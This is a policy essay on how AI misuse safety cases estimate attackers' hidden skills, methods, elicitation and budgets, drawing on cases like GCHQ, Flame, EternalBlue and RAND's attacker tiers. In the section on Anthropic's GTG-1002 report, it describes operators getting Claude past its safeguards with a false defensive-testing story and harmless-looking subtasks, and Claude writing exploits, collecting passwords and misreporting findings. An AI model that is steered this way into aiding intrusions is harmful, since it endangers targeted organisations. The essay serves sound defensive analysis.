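# Unknown attacker capabilities in safety cases for AI misuse

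## What a misuse safety case claims about attackers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades, often for a regulator to review. Since 2024, developers of the most capable AI models and researchers in and around government have been adapting the method to AI.

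Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a model's help. A criminal might use a model to break into a hospital's computers, or a state might use one to prepare an attack on a power grid. In a misuse safety case, a developer argues that its model will not help such attackers cause unacceptable harm. That conclusion depends on the attackers as well as the model. However extensively the developer tests its model, it cannot test the attackers, and the most capable of them keep their abilities secret.

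### Origins and adoption

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that before then, firms in sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly showed that a system was safe by following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a firm could follow every rule without assessing the safety of the whole system. When a safety case is required, the system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that the risk is acceptable, and proof of following a standard is not enough. The method later spread to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving vehicles.

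Safety cases have had critics throughout their history. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) discuss the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's complaint that people who write safety cases often leave out important threats and that reviewers may not notice. Both would miss an attack method known only to an intelligence service. As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" against each system, an idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

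Developers took up the idea in 2024. By August, Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its policy for more dangerous future models, and one of Google DeepMind's levels of protection included a safety case checked by a red team, a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, reported both steps on 23 August 2024 when it announced its own research on safety cases, which dealt mainly with loss of control over AI. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), co-written with AISI staff, provided a template for cyber misuse in November 2024.

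### The parts of a safety case

In an example simplified from that template, a developer plans to release a model to anyone with an online account. The developer's top claim is that the release creates no unacceptable cyber risk. A claim is a statement that the argument must support, and this one is far too broad to test, so the developer breaks it into smaller claims, one for each way somebody might do serious damage with the model. One of these concerns a data analyst with technical training but little knowledge of security, who wants to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a water supply. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this analyst to the level of a junior security professional, someone with one to three years in the job.

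No one will test that claim on a real water company, so the developer instead claims that the model scores no higher than junior professionals on a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. This claim is narrow enough to check directly with test scores and an independent review of the tests. The arguments are the steps that connect claims. Goemans and colleagues mostly use decomposition, which splits a broad claim into its parts, and substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar.

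Each step holds only on certain assumptions, which the developer writes down as side-claims. A side-claim is an assumption that lets one claim stand in for another. Four of them in the water-supply example concern the attacker:

- The coverage claim: the developer's list includes the easiest routes to serious damage.
- The threshold claim: a model that scores no higher than junior professionals on the exercises gives the attacker no help that matters.
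- The elicitation claim: the testers got as much out of the model as the attacker could.
- The effort claim: the attacker spends at most $1,000 and several weeks.

In the original template, the limits on money and time are part of the definition of the attacker. Stating them as a claim makes it easier to see that they could be wrong.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false even though its evidence is sound. One defeater for the threshold claim is that evaluators under commercial pressure to release the model may choose exercises it happens to do badly. The scores would be accurate, but the conclusion about the water supply would not follow from them.

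The analyst in the example is a threat actor, meaning any person, group or state that might use the model to cause harm. Uplift is the increase in harm, or in the chance of success, over what the attacker could achieve without the model. Goemans and colleagues count uplift only when the model makes an attacker as effective as one of a higher class. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, instead estimate the expected harm with the model available and subtract the expected harm without it.

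The choice of measure can change the result. Suppose the analyst succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred alone and in three with the model, while a junior professional succeeds in ten. By subtraction, the model has tripled the expected harm, but by the class measure it has provided no uplift, because the analyst still falls short of the junior professional. Goemans and colleagues accept that their measure is coarse and call for one that would also capture larger or more frequent attacks.

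### Inability and safeguard arguments

The developer in the example makes an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe even without safeguards because it lacks the dangerous capability. In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues compare such a model to a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant. In a safeguard argument, the robber is instead an able adult in jail. The developer concedes that the model is capable but argues that refusals, account checks, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and similar measures stop misuse. Once models improve enough that tests show meaningful uplift from an unprotected model, the developer can no longer argue inability and has to argue from safeguards.

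Both arguments rely on people who imitate attackers. For an inability argument, they carry out elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, surrounding software and further training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, states that the amount of elicitation should match what a motivated bad actor would do. For a safeguard argument, a red team tries to get past the protections. In either case, a failed attempt is reassuring only if the testers were at least as capable as the attackers the developer is worried about.

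The 2024 framework explicitly requires the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users at finding ways to cause harm. To show that it is, the developer would first have to work out who those users might be, what resources they probably have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe.

### Four things a developer may not know

The developer may not know four things about an attacker: the skills and tools it already has, the attack methods it has never made public, how much it can get out of the model, and how much time and money it will spend. In the water-supply example, underestimating each of these undermines a different side-claim.

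The threshold claim depends on the skills and tools an attacker already has. The developer chose its pass mark with an inexperienced analyst in mind, but a real attacker might already know how to exploit a flaw and lack only a way to find one. The model could supply that missing step even if it fails most of the exercises and scores below the pass mark. Goemans and colleagues warn that a technically skilled attacker could also build the model into an agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, and achieve more than by chatting with the model.

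However, underestimating attackers' skill can also lead a developer to overestimate risk. Uplift is the difference between what attackers can do with the model and without it, so a developer will exaggerate the model's effect if it fails to recognize that attackers could already do everything the model offers. Underestimating skill is dangerous when attackers' skills complement the model's partial help, because the developer will then underestimate the risk.

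Secret attack methods could undermine the coverage claim. The developer tests the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model that cannot help with these will not help with harder ones. This holds only if the developer knows which routes are easiest. A state may have a method that needs less skill, or different skills, than any route the developer tests, and the model might be good at the steps it requires. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater and note that attack methods can be kept from the public for national security reasons. More testing of the same routes would not help, because the secret method is not among them.

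Whether the elicitation claim holds depends on how much capability the attacker can draw out of the model. A determined test can draw out far more than a casual one. Shah and colleagues cite work in which Glazunov and Brand improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps. Attackers who discover such improvements have no reason to disclose them. States may also have collections of software vulnerabilities that no evaluator has seen, and could use them to train the model further. Weak elicitation can only make the model look safer than it is, whereas a mistake about the attacker's skill can err in either direction.

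The effort claim depends on the attacker's time and money, and published assumptions about these differ widely. The analyst in the cyber template has $1,000, and the novice in the 2025 safeguard case of Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000. Goemans and colleagues describe well-resourced states that spend several years and between $10 million and $1 billion on one operation. In the water-supply example, a larger budget buys more attempts and more computing for each attempt, so a score that testers obtained on a small budget is weaker evidence of what the attacker will achieve.

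An attacker with a hundred times the expected budget can also buy the other things on the list by hiring specialists, purchasing unpublished vulnerabilities and paying for further training of the model. The four guesses are therefore likely to be wrong together, and a margin large enough to cover any one of the errors may not cover all four.

In a safeguard argument, much of this uncertainty becomes a claim about the red team. In their 2025 example, Clymer and colleagues require the red team's members to be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and to have competitive resources and good incentives. As evidence, they propose that the developer hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success and give them at least the resources a novice would have. This evidence covers only the red team, while the novice is defined as someone with little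 or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. If more able people also try to misuse the model, the claim about the red team can be true while the developer underestimates the total risk.

How long an attacker will persist matters even more here than in an inability argument, because these safeguards work largely by making misuse slow. The 2025 example includes a "willingness to pay" distribution, which estimates how long novices will keep trying. If real attackers are more patient than estimated, the safeguards will deter fewer of them.

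### Hazards that hide and adapt

Shah and colleagues distinguish AI risks that involve an adversary from those that don't. Where there is no adversary, standard practices such as testing can reduce risk drastically. Aircraft engineers, for example, can test what a bird strike does to a propeller, and ordinarily don't have to worry that someone will seek out the conditions they left untested. In misuse, the user is the adversary and may put in far more effort than the developer's own testers. A hundred failed attacks by a red team sample only the attacks that team could think of, so they are weaker evidence about future attacks than a hundred uneventful landings are about future landings.

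When attackers conceal their capabilities, a developer's underestimate is harder to correct. An engineer who underestimates how often a valve sticks can find out from maintenance records. But a state with an unpublished attack method has good reason to leave no record of it, so the developer may go on believing its first guess.

Attackers also respond to what the developer does. If a developer publishes a list of the attacks it tested, attackers could learn which ones it did not test. After release, a much larger group of people looks for ways around the safeguards, and Clymer and colleagues warn that those who find one may share it with novices who would not have found it alone. In their example, the developer has to keep testing for as long as the model is in use.

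Safety engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with deliberate attack. Feakins and colleagues object to AI researchers blurring the two, and to AI developers relying too heavily on tests at the point of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. An inability argument depends almost entirely on tests that found no dangerous capability. AISI wrote in 2024 that such negative evidence deserves trust only if the developer can also show that the search was reliable, for example that the red team was sufficiently capable and had good incentives. For misuse, the red team has to be as capable as the attacker, whose capability the developer must estimate.

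## What attackers keep secret, and what governments can tell developers

A developer that estimates attackers' abilities from public sources misses whatever the attackers have hidden. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that information about the most a state can do is classified, and that public evidence supports only limited inferences about it. But secrets that have come out years later give some idea of how far public knowledge can lag behind.

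### Three secrets that came out

The longest of these lags concerns public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Cryptographers had long assumed this was impossible. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis describes how he came to think otherwise while working for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He proved that such a system could exist in an internal report of January 1970.

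His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied a practical method in November 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers and openly sends their product, N, to the sender. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can recover the message from that remainder. An eavesdropper who knows only N would first have to find its factors, which is impractical if the primes are large enough.

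Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working outside GCHQ, published the idea in 1976. The method now called RSA, of which Cocks's is a special case, followed in April 1977. GCHQ had been ahead by about six years on the principle and by more than three on a working method. The public did not learn of this until GCHQ officially disclosed it in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that the agency put the first of six internal papers on the internet and that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) announced the release of facsimiles of two papers Ellis wrote in 1970.

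GCHQ's lead was in protecting messages, so it is only indirect evidence about attackers. But it shows that academics could be years behind a closed group on a fundamental idea and not find out until two decades after they caught up. The lead was also incomplete. Ellis writes that nobody in the closed community had anticipated the knapsack scheme, an early rival system by Ralph Merkle and Hellman, although that scheme proved weak.

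The second secret came out because investigators found it on victims' computers. On 28 May 2012, Kaspersky Lab, the Hungarian laboratory CrySyS and Iran's computer emergency team announced the discovery of Flame, a spyware program. Flame spread by posing as a Windows update, so it needed a signature that Windows would accept as Microsoft's. Its makers got one by attacking MD5, a function that condenses a file of any length into 128 bits. One of Microsoft's licensing services signed certificates by signing their MD5 values, so a signature on a harmless certificate was also valid for a malicious one with the same value. In a chosen-prefix collision attack, the attacker starts with two different texts and calculates random-looking additions that give both the same value.

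Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at CWI, the Dutch institute for mathematics and computer science, had helped invent this kind of attack and expected to find his own version in Flame. But forensic software he had written, which reconstructs the missing half of a colliding pair from the surviving half, revealed an unpublished variant. Flame's makers apparently carried out the attack in February 2010, so it stayed hidden for a little over two years. Stevens said at the time that designing it had required world-class cryptanalysis.

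Three years later, Stevens was less impressed. Fillinger and Stevens (2015), in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, estimated that one collision took 2^49.3 MD5 operations, or roughly 40,000 hours on a single processor core. An attack published in 2009 needed about 2^44.55, so the secret version took about 27 times as much computation. They found "no indications at all of superior techniques". Anyone could have downloaded programs for a comparable attack since June 2009. Outsiders knew the mathematics but had overlooked the target, a licensing service that Microsoft had forgotten while moving its new signatures away from MD5.

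Fillinger and Stevens also report a rare public attempt to infer an upper limit on a state's resources. An anonymous reviewer of their paper reasoned that Flame's makers would not have developed a new attack variant if they could have found a collision by generic search, which takes about 2^64.85 operations. If so, they probably lacked that much computing power. But the makers could also have avoided this work by using the public programs, and evidently chose not to. They may have had other reasons for using their own attack, in which case the inference about their computing power fails.

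In the third case, the secret got out through theft. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former employees said the agency used it for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other NSA tools. When the agency learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. The group published a large set of the Windows tools on 14 April (Roberts, 2017, *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*). Four weeks later, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted the data on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, among other places.

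The Shadow Brokers had released working attack code that even a novice could use. A safety case written in early 2017 for an attacker with little security knowledge would have been out of date by mid-April, even if the AI model had not changed. A developer that considers only amateurs can therefore still be wrong because of what states have hidden.

Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, counted five serious zero-days in the leaked NSA tools. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Microsoft had fixed one of the five in 2014, after someone used it in an attack. It fixed the other four only when the NSA reported them. Schneier concluded that nobody else had discovered these four, but a reader objected that we know only that nobody else had announced them. Another state could have found the same flaws and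 kept them secret too.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

Five flaws are too few to generalise from. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) reports on a much larger sample, which Ablon and Andy Bogart studied at RAND, an American research organisation. A private research group gave them data on 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, and the flaws behind them. Ablon and Bogart code-named the group BUSBY and treated it as a stand-in for a state.

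Some of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so nobody could know how long they would last. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, though a quarter became public within about a year and a half and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. They found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret, probably because they had too little data.

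They also measured how often somebody else found one of BUSBY's flaws and disclosed it. This happened to 5.7% of them in a year, to under 1% in 90 days and to 40% over the whole fourteen years. (The Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) gives 40% as the share still *unknown* to the public. Both may be right, since Ablon places some flaws between the two states, such as those that a maker removed by rewriting its code.)

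The survival estimates are a better guide than the yearly rate to how long a state can expect to keep a flaw to itself. If flaws became public at a steady 5.7% a year, they would stay secret for about 17 years on average instead of 6.9. Ablon's 5.7% is the median of many one-year periods, so a few years in which many flaws became public hardly affect it.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of independent rediscovery, 12.7% across more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system. For those two products, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. The sample included popular products that many people were searching for flaws at the same time, which may explain part of the difference from BUSBY's private stock.

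Neither study measures how often two secretive groups hold the same flaw. Clary (2017) notes in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that RAND counted flaws that became public, whereas critics of stockpiling worry about flaws that a rival finds and also keeps secret. Ablon herself calls the overlap between such groups "a big unknown". The data also don't cover theft, which is how others obtained EternalBlue.

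The main lesson for a misuse safety case is that if a developer's testers work only with published flaws, they may learn of a flaw years after attackers do. Going by RAND's average, a state could acquire a flaw in 2026 that those testers will first read about in 2033. But BUSBY is only a stand-in, and Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar datasets. The data also end in 2016, before language models could search code for flaws. If defenders now use such models to find flaws sooner, flaws may not stay secret as long.

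BUSBY's developers finished more than 70% of their exploits within a month, so a model that writes exploits faster would save a group like this only a few weeks. The group could gain more from a model that finds new flaws, because it would have more to exploit. An AI developer that tests only exploit-writing could therefore miss the help that matters most to a skilled attacker.

### Only exposed secrets can be counted

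RAND could include flaws that were still secret because BUSBY let the researchers see them. Nobody outside government has comparable access to what states keep secret. GCHQ's lead is known because GCHQ released its papers, Flame because investigators found it, and EternalBlue because thieves published it. Any secrets that were never released, discovered or leaked are missing from the public record, however many there are.

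Outsiders know only about the secrets that have come to light, which makes secrets appear shorter-lived than they are. For example, a state might have acquired ten secret methods in 2010, of which five came to light after four years and five are still hidden in 2026. An outsider who averages the known cases will conclude that secrets last four years. The true average is already ten years, and it rises each year the other five stay hidden.

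Deliberate releases add to the distortion. Ellis explains that officials normally allow publication only once it is clear that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". Agencies therefore mostly release methods they no longer need, while a safety case has to cover the ones they still use.

The distortion can also make states look stronger than they are. An agency has little reason to announce that it spent years reinventing something available in a library, and journalists have little reason to report it. Flame is useful evidence partly because its makers never chose to reveal it, and its mathematics turned out to be clumsier than published work. There may be many more secret programmes like it, so the exposed cases can't show whether the typical secret lead is larger or smaller than the known ones. The largest secret lead must be at least as large as the largest that has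 come to light, which gives a developer worried about the most capable attacker a minimum but no maximum.

### What developers have seen states do with AI

AI has given investigators of state hacking a new source of evidence. A state that uses a company's model over the internet sends its instructions through the company's computers, where staff may notice them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected suspicious activity on its service. After investigating, it attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

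The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers succeeded in a few cases.

Anthropic reported that people chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, while Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. The operators got past its safeguards by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their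 own. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outsiders soon disputed how much the model had done. This is hard to settle partly because a percentage of an operation can mean several things. If a model runs a thousand routine scans and a person then decides where to break in, the model has performed nearly all of the steps but perhaps little of the skilled work.

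The article *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports further objections from researchers, who told reporters at the time that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input and were little better at automating attacks than tools that had existed for decades. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, wrote, "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here." The group had also relied on common open-source tools, which defenders know well. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

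Another complaint, noted in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Investigators of an intrusion usually publish these technical traces, which other defenders can search for on their own networks. Without them, others had little means of checking Anthropic's account.

Most of these objections are about uplift, and a developer could accept them all and still learn something about attackers. If Anthropic's attribution is right, a state-sponsored group was willing to build special software around a commercial model and deceive the model into cooperating. Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that sophisticated attackers might not find this worth the trouble while models were no better than people, since the attackers could pursue their goals directly. They made an exception for models that allow large-scale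 automation. The GTG-1002 campaign fits that exception because Claude made thousands of requests at its peak, often several a second.

The case reveals much less about what the attackers held back. Beaumont's remark that they invented nothing new applies only to the tools that Anthropic saw. A careful state would hesitate to type an unpublished exploit into a foreign company's service, where an employee might read it. It could keep its best methods for the parts of an operation that it runs on its own machines.

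Anthropic has since reported on many more groups. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026* with 37 labels of the same kind as GTG-1002. Some of these labels may refer to criminals rather than states, because developers track both in the same way. The November 2025 report covered a single campaign, so the rise from one label to 37 does not measure growth in misuse.

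Detected misuse gives only a lower bound on the real amount. Suppose a developer catches 10 state campaigns in a year. If it catches half of them, there were 20, and if it catches one in 20, there were 200. To work out which, the developer would need to know about the campaigns it missed. It can have its own staff stage attacks and see how many its monitors catch, but this only measures how well it detects attackers the staff can imitate. Attackers who get caught are also likely to be less careful than those who don't, so the detected campaigns may understate attackers' skill as well as their number.

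Developers cannot detect some misuse, because a state can run a model on its own computers if the model is freely downloadable or if the state has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The lower bound also holds only if the reported cases are what the developer believes them to be. The missing indicators of compromise matter because a developer that relies on such reports in a safety case is often relying on attributions that nobody else has been able to check.

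### What governments can add

National agencies have sources that developers lack. Cyber-defence agencies may investigate intrusions that victims never make public, and intelligence agencies spy on foreign hackers and build their own attack tools. These agencies could share what they know by briefing a developer, helping to test its model, or having people with security clearances review its safety case.

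In a confidential briefing, an agency might tell the developer only that one of its assumptions is wrong. In the water-supply example, it could warn that attackers already have a tool for the step the developer treats as hardest, or that they know a route the developer never tested. Goemans and colleagues list this kind of untested route as a defeater. The developer could correct its case without learning how the agency knew.

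The NSA's dealings with Microsoft suggest how well this would work. US agencies use the Vulnerability Equities Process to decide whether to report each flaw they find or keep it for their own use. Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, said about 90% of flaws go to the companies that make the software. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the agency's deputy director, said disclosing them all would be "unilateral disarmament". EternalBlue was among the flaws the NSA kept. Officials discussed early on whether it was too dangerous to keep secret, but they told Microsoft only after it was stolen. By then, according to a former official, the stolen tools' intelligence value was already "degraded".

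A developer should expect the same pattern in briefings. Agencies will say the most about methods they have no use for and the least about their best ones, which other states may also have. An agency may even withhold what it knows about a foreign attacker if the warning could expose a spy or an intercepted channel. Agencies have become somewhat more open over time. Hannigan conceded that GCHQ had not been "instinctively keen to share with academia", but said it had since published several advances promptly, along with details of an encryption design that had failed.

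At best, a government knows the ceiling of its own capability and has estimates of everyone else's. Barnett and Thiergart remark that the ceiling of state capability is classified, but even someone with the right clearance could not simply look it up. Clary cites the security specialists Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who saw no clear evidence that the zero-days used by Russia and China overlap with those of American agencies. If they don't overlap, even a complete inventory of one country's methods would be a poor guide to another's.

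Joint testing can partly overcome an agency's reluctance to share what it knows, because government specialists can try their own secret methods with the model and report only whether it helped. This also brings the testers closer to Barnett and Thiergart's standard that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding ways to misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but warn that evaluators may not match states. The developer can help by giving the testers things an attacker would not have, such as a version of the model without safety training.

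Such tests are awkward to arrange. A tester who enters a classified method into the developer's ordinary service discloses it to the developer, so the agency may insist on running the model on its own secure computers. The developer must then trust the agency with the weights, or at least with a version stripped of its protections. If the agency also conducts attacks, it may want to use the model for them.

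If the model helps testers with a secret method, the developer knows that its inability argument is wrong for that method, even if nobody will tell it what the method was. If the model does not help, the developer knows only that these testers could not make it useful for the methods they tried.

A reviewer whom the government has cleared to read secret material can compare a company's safety case with intelligence about attackers and look for contradictions. Without such a reviewer, a contradiction could go unnoticed. An intelligence analyst may know that a foreign group has automated some step of an attack without knowing that the safety case assumes the opposite, and the company's staff don't know what the group can do. Few people are likely to have both the clearance and enough knowledge of AI, and many of those who do may work, or have worked, for the agencies whose evidence they would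 be judging.

### Evidence the reader may not see

A developer that uses any of this help ends up relying on evidence it cannot publish, even though its safety case is supposed to convince other people. Readers cannot propose a defeater for evidence they have never seen, or tell whether a secret assessment was careful. The dispute over GTG-1002 shows how quickly withheld evidence causes trouble, even without state secrets. Anthropic withheld the technical traces, and outside experts could not settle whether to believe its account.

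Attackers can read a public safety case. If a developer tightens a threshold and says an agency advised it to, attackers learn that the agency has found something. Leaving out the explanation helps only a little, because a sudden unexplained change is also informative.

One partial remedy is an attested summary, a public statement in which a named agency vouches for a conclusion without giving its evidence. "The agency has reviewed this safety case and has no objection" could describe a month-long search by a dozen specialists or a quick read by one official. A more useful statement would specify who did the review, what they compared and when. For the water-supply example, it might say that reviewers compared the developer's list of attack routes with every method known to the agency in June 2026, and found no easier route for an attacker with $1,000. Readers would still have to trust the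 finding, but they could see which side-claim it supports, and that it does not cover richer attackers or methods the agency learned of later.

But an agency has good reason to prefer the vague version, because a foreign state with an easier route would learn from the precise one that the agency does not know about that route. The more exactly an attestation describes the agency's search, the more it reveals about what the agency has missed.

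A second remedy is to publish the safety case and put the secret evidence in a classified annex for cleared reviewers. Barnett and Thiergart argued in an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. With an annex, a developer can state every assumption publicly and justify some of them privately. Readers can then see which parts of the argument depend on evidence they must take on trust. In the water-supply example, if only the threshold claim rests on the annex, a sceptic can assume that claim is false and check whether the rest of the case, such as the safeguards, would still make the release acceptable.

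This works as long as the developer can safely publish the assumption itself, which will sometimes not be the case. If the annex deals with a type of attack that no one has discussed in public, stating the assumption would reveal the attack. The developer would have to leave the assumption out of the published case, and the argument would wrongly appear complete to readers.

An agency has a motive to sign the attestation if it wants to use the model for its own operations or wants the country's AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals. A developer could ask for reviewers from a body that does not conduct attacks, or from a second country, though each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak.

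A government could also promise to publish the evidence after a fixed period, so that later readers could judge whether its attestation had been honest. When GCHQ claimed to have invented public-key cryptography first, outsiders could examine its papers. But GCHQ took 27 years to make that claim public, and a developer has only months to decide whether to release a model.

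## Sorting attackers into tiers and choosing which ones count

A developer may not know what real attackers can do, but it can specify an attacker's skill, money, time and access, and argue that its model won't help anyone who fits that description. In the claim about the water supply, for example, the attacker is a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks. The developer then has to decide how to divide attackers into tiers defined this way, and which tiers its safety case must cover.

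### RAND's five levels of operational capacity

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) published a scale of attackers that later work on AI misuse has borrowed. The report dealt with theft of a model's weights and drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its five levels of operational capacity run from OC1 to OC5. Each level has an upper limit, and each includes everything that the levels below it can do. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

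| Level | Staff and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target beforehand | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
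| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million; much less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access beforehand; insiders have significant access | Well-known criminal groups; well-resourced terrorists; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and similar fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
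| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state help as OC4 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

These levels describe operations, and one attacker can carry out operations at several levels. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. A developer that wants to cover "states" therefore has to decide how much effort a state would devote to the harm in question. A state might spend a billion dollars on one target and give another to a small team with a modest budget.

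The budgets are also an incomplete measure of capability. They cover spending on one operation, and RAND warns that a state pays little to reuse tools it has already built. A red team with $10 million and a year would still lack the infrastructure of an OC4 attacker.

Some of the scale needs reinterpreting before a developer can use it for misuse. RAND meant access to the AI company, but in the water-supply example the relevant access is to the water company. RAND also put insiders and criminal syndicates in one level because defending against either takes a comparable investment. That is a poor reason to group them in a safety case for misuse. An employee who already has the passwords may need a model's technical knowledge, while a syndicate may want the model's help to attack more companies at once, so a developer would learn little about one from a test of the other.

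RAND acknowledges that it simplified. The levels mark points on a continuum, and it advises readers to adjust them where their own threats differ.

### The tiers in the cyber template

Goemans and colleagues use seven tiers in their cyber template, and the lower ones differ mainly in skill. The non-technical novice, for example a disgruntled worker, has no coding or security expertise. The technical non-expert and the cybersecurity apprentice come next (the analyst and the junior professional in the water-supply example), followed by the practitioner, who has three to ten years of professional experience. All four have at most $1,000 to spend. The top two tiers are for states. A moderately resourced state spends $1 million to $10 million and several months on an operation, and this tier also includes companies that sell intrusion services. A well-resourced state spends up to $1 billion and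 takes years.

The template lists a "cybersecurity expert" between the practitioner and the states but doesn't define one. The budget jumps from $1,000 to at least $1 million across this gap, and most of RAND's OC3 falls inside it. A developer that adopted the template would have to write its own description of an organised criminal group.

Goemans and colleagues equate their novice with OC1 and their two state tiers with OC4 and OC5. The novice matches OC1 only loosely. OC1 includes people with some professional security expertise, which the novice lacks, but it allows only days, while the template allows the novice weeks. So two developers could both claim to have covered OC1 after testing quite different people.

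Unlike RAND's definitions, the template specifies which AI tools each attacker already has. The apprentice uses commercial models and basic AI-enabled tools, while a well-resourced state builds its own systems, for example by further training models on private data. A developer needs this information to measure uplift, because an attacker who loses access to one model can often switch to another.

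The template measures uplift as a move into a higher tier. A well-resourced state is already in the top tier, so it can never count as receiving uplift. A developer could therefore truthfully report no uplift for the most dangerous attacker without running any tests.

### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

Developers have also worked together on attacker descriptions through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives advice on threat modelling, which means anticipating who might misuse a model and how. It recommends that companies write down what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how capable different attackers are, from novices to advanced persistent threats. The latter are skilled, well-funded groups,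 often working for states, that can stay inside a network for years.

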